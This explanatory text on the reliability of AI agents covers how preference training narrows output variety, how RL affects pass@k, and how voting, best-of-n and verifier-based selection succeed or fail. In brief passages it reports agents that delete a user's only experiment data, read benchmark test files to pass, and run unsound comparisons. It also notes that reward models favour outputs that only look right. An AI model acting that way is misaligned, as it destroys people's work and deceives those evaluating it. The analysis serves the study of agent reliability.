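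Lowering the temperature helps only because the lookup was already the most likely action. It keeps the actions in the same order of likelihood, whether or not the top one is right. If the immediate refund had been right, it would have made the agent worse. Training can make an unlikely action the most likely one, and a reward for the whole run can change an early choice because of its later consequences.

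The same power makes a training mistake harder to undo. Once the immediate refund has a probability of 0.76, no temperature setting can make the lookup the most likely action again. Doubling the temperature raises the lookup's probability from 0.17 to 0.27, but it also raises that of the unjustified refusal from 0.07 to 0.17.

In a model's outputs, the effect of training on human feedback can look like the effect of sampling at a lower temperature. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of early work, reports that models trained on human feedback had biases similar to those of the underlying models sampled at temperatures below 1. It also reports that the trained models' stated probabilities could become less well calibrated.

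### Evidence of lost variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test with human labels. They taught a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts by imitating existing summaries, then trained it further with PPO, using a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. Before and after the PPO training, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

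After a model was trained on human preferences, its summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, which suggests that it used a similar style whatever the post. Training made no meaningful difference to a measure of how often the summaries contradicted one another. Initial tests on general instructions also found no clear loss of variety, though Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on longer answers.

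When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries became worse and less varied, although according to the formula a higher β should keep the model closer to its starting point and so preserve more variety. They leave the cause open, but PPO only approximates the optimum, so the formula may be a poor guide to what a particular training run does.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity through each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after every stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, go through imitation, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. Think imitates reasoning written by only two other models, while Instruct learns from a wider range of sources. The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and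 measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

| Change in variety, as a percentage of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | −62 | −38 |
| Added by DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Added by reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little variety left. Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model and recovered some of the variety Think had lost, so the breadth of the examples matters a good deal. A third group of models went straight to reinforcement learning, without imitation or DPO, and kept 93% of the base model's variety.

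These results show that preference training can narrow the range of a current model's behaviour, and that imitation can narrow it more. The results can't be attributed to human judgement, because other models produced or judged much of the preference data.

Losing variety can be an improvement, because a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety came instead from correct outputs becoming more alike. The share was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 57% to 64% on the mathematical tasks, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. For an agent that processes refunds, the purpose of the training is to remove wrong answers, and losing a few correct alternatives may do no harm.

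### New abilities or more frequent successes?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic rewards on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

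A model given 128 attempts could guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems, which the models solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

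Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose, for example, that training raises the chance of success on one task from 30% to 90% but lowers it on a harder task from 2% to 0.1%.

| Average over the two tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| pass@256 | 0.997 | 0.61 |
| pass^8 | below 0.001 | 0.22 |

If Yue and colleagues are right, their finding is discouraging for research on new abilities and the limits of the model, but fairly encouraging for reliability. People who have to deploy the model would see a large gain, because a task that succeeds only once in fifty attempts was never dependable.

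Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also say that training with automatic rewards often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k, and they attribute this to the usual form of the KL penalty. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that such training has largely failed to move models past the limits of their starting versions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), however, argues that a suitable curriculum, meaning the choice and order of training problems, can take a model beyond those limits.

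In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the reply most relevant to agents. They argue that many attempts cannot replace a sequence of dependent steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent first has to identify the director and then search for that person. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer such questions with a search tool, using 200 problems and a reward for exactly correct answers. They then ran it 64 times on each of 100 test questions that needed two linked searches.

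The result was the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. Pass@1 fell from 0.363 to 0.335, while pass@64 rose from 0.77 to 0.81. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting agent had never solved in 64 runs, and lost one that the starting agent could solve. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence of new ability, but six questions are a small sample for that conclusion. If the two agents were equally capable and each of the six questions were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also describe the mechanism as shifting probability among strategies that the starting model already had, which is close to what Yue and colleagues describe.

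The comparison with imitation is more convincing. Another copy of the model was trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 problems. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine test questions that this copy never solved, and the copy solved one that the agent never did. Imitation also narrowed the model's behaviour. In 64 runs of a question, the starting agent used about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the reinforcement-trained agent about 46, and the imitating agent about 15. So reinforcement learning does not always narrow an agent's behaviour. However, the starting model had already had instruction training, so some narrowing may have happened before the experiment began.

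### What is missing for human feedback

The experiments on both sides of this dispute used automatic rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about human feedback. The most important difference is in which outputs get rewarded. A program that checks answers against a correct solution rewards very few wrong ones, so the narrowing tends to favour right answers. A reward model trained on people's judgements can give a high reward to an output that only looks right, such as the immediate refund.

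None of these studies measures an agent's pass^k before and after training on human preferences. Kirk and colleagues used human labels but tested summaries, and Zhai and colleagues tested an agent without using human labels. Cursor's A/B test involved both an agent and human reactions, but it did not repeat tasks. The commercial models in the Princeton study have presumably all had some training on human feedback, and their outcome consistency was still low. Such training is therefore not enough to make an agent consistent, but the study can't show whether it helped, because it did not include versions of the same models without that training.

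A simple, direct test would run one model before and after training on human preferences, using the same tasks and harness, with perhaps 20 runs per task for each version. Reporting both pass@1 and pass^k would show whether the agent had become more consistent or only more successful on average. The test would also need to count the tasks that the agent sometimes solved before training but never solved afterwards.

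### What narrowing leaves for later selection

Training can make selection fail by leaving no good output among the samples. In the refund example, eight samples taken before training include the right action with probability 0.996. After training on the mistaken preference with β at 0.5, the probability is 0.78, so a perfect verifier could still select the right action in most cases. With β at 0.1 it is 0.0006, so even a perfect verifier would almost never have the right action to select. Using the same reward model as the verifier would not help in either case, because it would pick the immediate refund again.

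Karouzos and colleagues measured this effect with majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points from 56%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points from 93%. The Think model gained less partly because it had little room to improve. Every model's pass@16, the share of problems that at least one of 16 samples answers correctly, was between 94% and 97%.

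Comparing models of equal accuracy avoids that problem. On a set of algebra questions, a model trained only by reinforcement learning and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. The reinforcement-learning model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7. Variety in the wording of correct answers can't help a vote by itself. A likelier explanation is that a more varied model also makes more varied mistakes, so no single wrong answer collects as many votes.

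When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting lowers accuracy. This happened to every model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions.

The best model for a single attempt may therefore not be the best one for repeated sampling. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the problems with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%. That lead is only about four problems, but a team with good tests and a budget for 16 samples would have reason to choose Instruct.

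Kirk and colleagues suggested using models trained only by imitation when a later step will select among the outputs. Newer results show that whether this advice holds depends on the examples the model imitates. Think and the search agent that copied expert solutions both lost most of their output variety during imitation training. Imitating a wide range of sources reduces variety less.

Another approach is to change the reward so that training keeps more than one good option. GX-Chen and colleagues increase the reward for good outputs that were unlikely at the start. If two right actions begin with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and β is 0.5, an extra reward of about 0.2 for the rarer one makes them equally likely after training. In their tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, the method improved variety without reducing quality. The method depends on the reward identifying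 good outputs correctly, since it would also preserve a mistake that scored highly.

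## How much can choosing among several samples improve the result?

Instruct's lead over Think at 16 attempts is useful only if tests or another check can identify a working program among the 16. In general, the gain from sampling depends on how often the samples include a good output and how often the selection rule picks it.

### Three selection rules

The three common rules place different demands on the outputs and on the verifier, which is whatever judges them.

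- A majority vote returns the most common of n answers and needs no verifier.
- Best-of-n samples n outputs, has a verifier score each one and returns the output with the highest score.
- An accept-or-retry filter samples one output and has a verifier accept or reject it. After a rejection it samples again, until the verifier accepts an output or the attempts run out.

Voting suits answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a button choice. Two code patches that fix the same bug rarely match, because they may use different variable names or edit different files. To vote on patches, the system therefore needs a way to test whether they are equivalent, such as running them on the same inputs and grouping those that give the same results. For a refund agent, the system could compare the final database records and ignore the wording of the messages.

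A substitute that takes less compute is to pick the patch whose text most resembles the others. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, with eight patches per issue from each of four models. This method resolved 1 to 7 percentage points more of the issues than picking a patch at random.

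Best-of-n works on any output that a verifier can score, but the scores have to distinguish between the candidates. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a model as a judge of solutions to a set of school mathematics problems. When it scored solutions one at a time, with eight candidates per problem, the top score was tied on 93% of problems. Selecting by those scores gave 62.8% accuracy, while a plain vote gave 66.9%. Accuracy was 75.5% when the model compared the solutions in pairs.

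Only the accept-or-retry filter can return nothing, which is useful when a person can take over the request. The other two rules return an output even if every sample is bad.

All three rules assume that an output has no effect until the system selects it. This is true of a coding agent that writes eight patches in eight copies of a repository, but not of a support agent that issues refunds, because each refund takes effect when it is issued. The support agent would need a copy of the database to try actions on, or a check before each action.

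### Coverage is the ceiling

Coverage, also called pass@n, is the share of tasks for which at least one of n samples is right. If each sample on a task is independently right with probability p, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. No rule for selecting among the samples can be right more often than that. With p at 0.3, eight samples include a right one 94% of the time. With p at 0.01, they do so only 8% of the time, and it takes about 250 samples to reach 92%.

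*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub issues, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Across several models and tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly similar amount of coverage. Among the exceptions were the small Pythia models, which solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem.

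Users could not expect a 56% success rate, because the tests used to pick the good patches also defined success. A developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests. On mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues had to select answers without such tests, and increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 barely improved the results. Coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

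Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and judged over 90% of it valid, even on problems the model rarely solved, so the correct answers were not just lucky guesses. A better verifier could have used that reasoning to help identify them.

### What voting strengthens

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent samples is right with probability 0.6. The vote is right when at least three samples are right, which has probability

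10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 ≈ 0.68.

If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.32. With 101 samples the two figures become about 0.98 and 0.02, because adding samples makes the vote more likely to select whichever answer the model gives more often.

On a set of tasks split equally between the two kinds, voting over five samples raises outcome consistency from 0.04 to 0.13 but leaves the average success rate at 50%. Voting can therefore make an agent more consistent without making it right more often, as can training on a mistaken preference.

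When a task has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, a vote over enough samples will nearly always pick the right one. Voting can therefore succeed on a task that the model usually fails, as long as no single wrong answer is as common as the right one.

### The limit set by false acceptances

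Retrying until a verifier accepts may seem to allow unlimited improvement, but the verifier's mistakes set a limit. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a right output, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A fresh sample is right and accepted with probability pa, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted output is right is therefore

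pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula because every retry is a new draw with the same odds. If a = 0.9 and f = 0.2, accepted outputs are right 82% of the time when p = 0.5, but only 33% when p = 0.1. The table shows the effect of retries when p = 0.1.

| Attempts allowed | Right output returned | Wrong output returned | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
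| 5 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

Retrying turns empty results into answers, but two-thirds of those answers are wrong. This is still better than using the agent without a filter, which would leave 90% of its answers wrong.

Equivalently, the verifier multiplies the odds that an output is right by a/f, which is 4.5 here. When p is 0.1, making the verifier accept every right output raises the limit only from 33% to 36%, while halving its false acceptances raises it to 50%. A weaker agent needs a better verifier to reach the same accuracy. With a at 0.9, for 95% of accepted outputs to be right, f can be at most about 5% if the agent succeeds half the time, but only about 0.5% if it succeeds a tenth of the time.

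### Evidence from unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on short Python programs. They used the original unit tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier. They then used much larger test suites for the same problems to check which accepted programs worked. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers.

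Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites. For several models, the share of accepted programs that worked was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries would let them match that rate.

Programs accepted on later attempts were also more likely to be wrong. Every retry on a given task has the same odds of success, but easy tasks are finished early, so most later attempts are on hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues showed this with a simple model based on measurements of Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The verifier accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Programs accepted on the first attempt are then right 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

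If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy in this example is to stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the best policy is not to use the model at all. Stroebl and colleagues also replayed real samples from four models and found that, at a harm-to-benefit ratio of four, the best number of attempts was never more than five.

The experiment used short functions, models from 2024, and a verifier set up never to reject a correct program. These conditions affect the best number of attempts but not the formula.

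*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) argues that false acceptances matter less when the system makes few attempts. They lower the success rate by at most n × f, where n is the number of attempts and f is the false acceptance rate, compared with a verifier that accepts right outputs just as often but never accepts a wrong one. With five attempts and a false acceptance rate of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points. False acceptances therefore limit the gains from retrying most when the verifier is poor or the system retries many times.

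Iyengar also reports that wrong programs from more capable models pass the tests more often. This and Stroebl and colleagues' finding can both be true, because Iyengar counts the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues count the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 30% of the time and 15% of its wrong programs pass. If all right programs pass, 97% of the strong model's passing programs are right, compared with 74% of the weak model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

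### How far best-of-n moves the output

Best-of-n has a similar limit. Iyengar shows that as n grows, its success rate approaches the share of correct outputs among those the verifier scores highest. A verifier that is accurate on most outputs can therefore still select badly if it gives a few wrong ones the highest scores.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report both outcomes on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 in *AgentV-RL*. With a verifier they trained to check solutions step by step and run code, accuracy rose from 73.8% with 32 samples to 79.0% with 128. With an older reward model, EurusPRM-Stage1, it fell from 38.8% to 33.8%, because a larger set of samples was more likely to include a wrong solution that the reward model scored highly. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that many analyses of best-of-n leave this problem out because they assume an accurate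 verifier.

Although selection leaves the model unchanged, it changes how often the system returns each output, and KL divergence can measure the change. Assume that no two outputs have the same score, and take an output that scores higher than a share u of the model's outputs. It wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the output's original probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

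KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties make the distance smaller, so in general this is an upper bound. The bound is 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 3.17 nats for n = 64, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

The same factor shows that best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely. Best-of-8 is therefore fairly safe against rare mistakes, because an error that the model makes once in 10,000 runs can't appear more than eight times in 10,000 after selection. Training with a weak KL penalty can raise an output's probability by far more than a factor of n.

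The cap gives little protection against common mistakes. In the refund example, the agent issued an unjustified refund 30% of the time before training. If the reward model wrongly scores that action highest, best-of-8 selects it whenever it appears among the eight samples, which happens 94% of the time. Training on the same mistake with β at 0.5 raised the rate of unjustified refunds to 76%.

### Why samples from one model share errors

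Every sample comes from the same model with the same instructions and harness. If the model doesn't know how a library works, drawing another sample won't help. The formula for coverage still holds on each task, but p varies between tasks, so using the average p gives much too high an estimate of overall coverage.

In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

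Adding a second model helps only if it does better on the tasks that the first still fails. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail the same problems, and their success rates have a correlation of 0.80. Newer models may differ more. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 on every SWE-bench Verified task. The three models solved 76.1% of the tasks on average, and at least one of them solved 84.4%. When another language model chose among the three runs, the success rate was 78.2%, only 1.4 points (seven of the 500 tasks) above Claude Opus 4.5 alone.

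Verifiers share errors too. Iyengar found that for a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted the answer. Adding judges can then lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of accepting any right answer. Suppose also that 30% of wrong answers are convincing, that each judge has an 80% chance of accepting any of these, and that no judge accepts the rest. One judge accepts 24% of wrong answers. A large panel deciding by majority accepts nearly all the right answers and nearly all the convincing wrong ones, so it accepts about 30% of wrong answers. If half the samples are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 79% to 77%. In Iyengar's tests, adding judges had this effect on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

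### More samples do not provide a way to choose

Sunkaraneni and colleagues separate coverage from what they call identifiability, which is whether the available evidence distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. They prove that high coverage doesn't guarantee identifiability. For example, if exactly one of ten possible patches is broken, and a model produces all ten equally often no matter which one that is, then nine samples in ten are good. But even a million samples would not show which patch to avoid, because they look the same whichever one is broken. The proof shows only that this can happen. When right answers are more common than any particular wrong one, voting uses their frequency as evidence.

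Their main experiment shows how well selection can work with better evidence. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, made eight independent runs on each SWE-bench Verified task. Language-model calls then judged each patch, and the system dropped any patch that none of them approved. GPT-5.4 nano compared each pair of remaining patches twice, once in each order. A patch won only if it came out ahead both times, and the system returned the patch with the most wins. None of these steps used the hidden tests that graded the final result.

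| GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single run | 67.0% |
| Selected from eight runs | 76.4% |
| Coverage of eight runs | 79.0% |
| Coverage of sixteen runs | 79.2% |

Selection recovered 78% of the gap between the success rate of a separate single run and coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one of the eight patches was correct. Measured from the eight runs' average success rate of 68.4%, it recovered 75%. A better selector could have gained little more, because in 89% of the remaining failures none of the eight patches was correct.

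The increase from 67.0% to 76.4% also shows that a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one, since Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning reportedly scored 76.4% on the same benchmark. This is consistent with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, which rules out a match only when the stronger model's single-attempt success rate exceeds the share of the weaker model's accepted outputs that are correct. But doubling the runs to sixteen added only 0.2 points of coverage, so even with perfect selection, GPT-5.4 nano seems unable to match a model that solves well over 80% of tasks in one run.

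Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that a majority vote over repeated comparisons can make a weak verifier reliable, provided each comparison picks the better patch slightly more than half the time. By the earlier voting arithmetic, a comparison that is right 60% of the time becomes right about 98% of the time with 101 votes.

However, the guarantee holds only if votes favor the good patch in every pair of good and bad patches. If the bad patch wins 60% of the time on some pair, a majority of 101 votes picks the bad patch 98% of the time. The experiment's results fit this concern. Using three votes per pair instead of one raised the success rate from 75.5% to 76.2%, and more votes added little.

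New information can improve selection even when repetition does not. For eight patches per task from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers gave the comparing model access to the code repository as well as the issue and the patches. Tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, with coverage unchanged at 79.2%. Coverage can also improve without a clear gain in accuracy after selection. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a larger model raised coverage with 16 samples by 2.8 points, but accuracy after selection rose by only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

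### When selection raises pass^k

With a filter, pass^k depends on the success rate on each task after selection. Suppose an agent solves each of two tasks half the time, and the filter can retry without limit. On the first task, the verifier accepts 90% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones. On the second, it accepts 90% of both, so its verdict gives no information about whether an output is right.

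| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, task the verifier can judge | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Success rate, task it can't judge | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Average pass^8 | 0.004 | 0.33 |

The whole gain comes from the task where the verifier can distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. If the verifier were more likely to accept a wrong output than a right one on the other task, filtering would make the agent less reliable on that task.

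A high pass^k also requires the verifier to accept very few wrong outputs. A pass^8 of 0.9 on one task requires a success rate of about 98.7% per run. If the agent succeeds half the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs, reaching that rate requires the verifier to accept no more than about 1.2% of wrong ones.

The spread of a verifier's errors across tasks matters as much as their number. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, and a verifier accepts 90% of right outputs and, on average, 20% of wrong ones. If the 20% applies equally to every task, retrying until the verifier accepts an output, with no limit on attempts, gives a pass^8 of 0.20. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong output on a fifth of the tasks and none on the others, pass^8 is 0.80. Unit tests seem closer to the second pattern, since Stroebl and colleagues traced most of the false acceptances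 in their experiment to a subset of tasks with poor tests. Improving the tests for those tasks would increase reliability more than drawing more samples on all tasks.

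## How well can finished runs be judged?

Many tasks have no tests. In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) surveyed popular Python projects on GitHub and found that only 28% of about 365,000 suitable code changes came with tests. Choosing among finished runs of a task without tests requires another kind of verifier. An agent can write its own tests, or a language model, either trained for the purpose or only prompted, can judge the runs.

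### What each kind of verifier has to go on

| Verifier | Information it uses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Final state of the software | Accepts mistakes the tests don't cover, or rejects a valid solution the tests didn't anticipate |
| Tests an agent writes | Final state, plus the agent's reading of the task | Repeats the agent's misunderstanding of the task |
| Trained scoring model | The recorded run, or only the final patch | Overrates some wrong runs that differ from its training data |
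| Prompted language model | The same, plus written criteria | Accepts or rejects too readily, or gives many runs the same score |

Existing tests can't detect harm that an agent does on the way to a correct result. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two language models audit 2,518 runs by coding, terminal and data-analysis agents. Among the runs that counted as solved, one model found 3 that included an irreversible, destructive action, and the other found 14. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

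Passing repeatedly does not protect against this blind spot. *AgentSpy* (2026) examined 88 cases in which an agent had passed the same task three times out of three. In six of them, all involving the model deepseek-v4-flash, the agent had read the benchmark's test files in at least one run. All six would still count as full successes under pass^3.

Agent-written tests have helped less than one might expect. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared five verifiers on SWE-bench Verified. Each verifier chose one of 32 runs per task, for two coding models of different sizes. Two verifiers write tests and rank the patches by the results, and the other three are trained scoring models.

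| Tasks solved | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless (writes tests) | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE (writes tests) | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym (trained) | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE (trained) | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM (trained) | 62.0% | 74.6% |

For the larger model, three of the five verifiers did worse than a single run. SWE-RM's developers made this comparison, but they attribute part of the difference to how much text a verifier can read. Most earlier trained verifiers could read at most 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the runs were that short. When the developers raised their own model's limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, the share of tasks solved rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

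A trained scoring model of this kind reads the recorded run and produces a single token, YES or NO. The run's score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The model learns from runs labelled by tests, so it needs tests only during training, but it can pick up the tests' mistakes. It also needs a lot of examples. With fewer than about 5,000, selection sometimes got worse as the number of candidates grew, as it did with EurusPRM-Stage1.

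Prompted language models can judge runs without extra training, but some accept runs much more readily than others. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to judge coding runs from several versions of SWE-bench and terminal runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Human annotators had marked each run as failed or correct. The reported precision and recall imply the following acceptance rates for two of the models.

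| | Correct runs accepted | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, coding | 45% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 83% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | about 20% | about 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | about 49% | about 8% |

By the odds rule from the previous section, a verdict of "correct" on a coding run multiplies the odds that the run is right by 2.5 if it comes from GPT-5.5 and by 1.2 if it comes from Claude. If half the coding runs are right, about 72% of the runs GPT-5.5 accepts are right, compared with 55% of those Claude accepts.

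The paper's summary measure, F1, which combines precision and recall, makes the models look better than they are. The best F1 on terminal runs was 88%, but three-quarters of those runs had failed, so a judge that called every run a failure would have scored 86%. On coding runs, the same strategy would have scored 68%, higher than five of the six models. Terminal runs do seem easier to judge, since a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by about six to nine.

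### Getting a finer score from a language model

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* tries to get more information from a prompted model without training it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the task and two recorded runs and scores each run. Each run's score is the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, whereas an ordinary judge reports only the most probable score.

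Suppose that on a five-point scale the judge gives one run a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. It gives a second run a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. The most probable score is 5 for both, so an ordinary judge would report a tie. The expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9, which favour the second run.

The method refines this score in three ways. It uses 20 score levels instead of five, repeats the scoring, and asks about separate criteria. With p(g) as the probability of score g for criterion c on repeat k, the final score of a run is

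R = (1 / CK) × the sum of g × p(g) over all score levels, all K repeats and all C criteria.

For software tasks, the judge considers whether the run met every requirement, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

One task shows why the finer score helps. The agent had to make a database query faster without changing its output. In the successful run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, it gave up waiting, ran the original query on a modified copy of the database, and compared its new query against that. Gemini's written reasoning noticed the unsound comparison but described it as a minor difference. Over 100 evaluations, this is how each way of scoring ranked the two runs:

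| | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If a coin toss settled the ties, the ordinary judge would pick the successful run about 56% of the time. The finer score raises this to 77%, a substantial improvement, but it also gives a definite wrong answer in almost a quarter of evaluations.

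On Terminal-Bench 2, the current version of the benchmark, the team measured how often the judge scored a successful run above a failed run of the same task. Moving to 20 scoring levels raised this accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of repeats from one to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Repetition soon stops helping, for the same reason that extra votes do. Each of the three criteria alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

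The method requires access to token probabilities, which several commercial models don't provide. The team therefore had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of the two runs and gave that analysis to Gemini to score. Accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 gave whole-number scores itself. After 16 repeats, the gap shrank to 2.1 points (81.2% against 79.1%), so avoiding ties accounted for much of the initial advantage.

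### Comparing 20 runs without comparing every pair

The judge looks at two runs at a time, and 20 runs make 190 pairs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduces this number with a tournament:

1. The system arranges the runs in a random ring and compares each run with its two neighbours, which takes 20 comparisons. Each run appears once as the first in a pair and once as the second, so a judge that favours one position gives no run an overall advantage.
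2. The runs with the best results so far become pivots. With three pivots, the system compares each of the other 17 runs with each pivot (51 comparisons) and the pivots with one another (3 comparisons).
3. The system returns the run with the best average result over all its comparisons.

This adds up to 74 comparisons, but the algorithm skips any pair it already compared in the ring, so the actual number is between 68 and 70.

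In each comparison, a run gets a fraction of a win. The system rescales the two scores to between 0 and 1 and puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, so even a run with a perfect score gets only 0.73 of a win against a run with the lowest score. Many slight preferences can therefore outweigh one strong one.

Selection with a few pivots is almost as accurate as comparing every pair. With 20 runs per task on Terminal-Bench 2, an average run succeeded 52.6% of the time. Selection raised this to 66.2% with three pivots, 67.1% with nine, and 67.4% when every pair was compared.

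### How much of the available gain does selection capture?

That 20-run experiment used a weaker agent that left a lot of room for improvement. The paper's main results use stronger ones.

| | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per task | 5, all from GPT-5.5 | 3, from three different models |
| Average single run | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| After selection | 86.5% | 78.2% |
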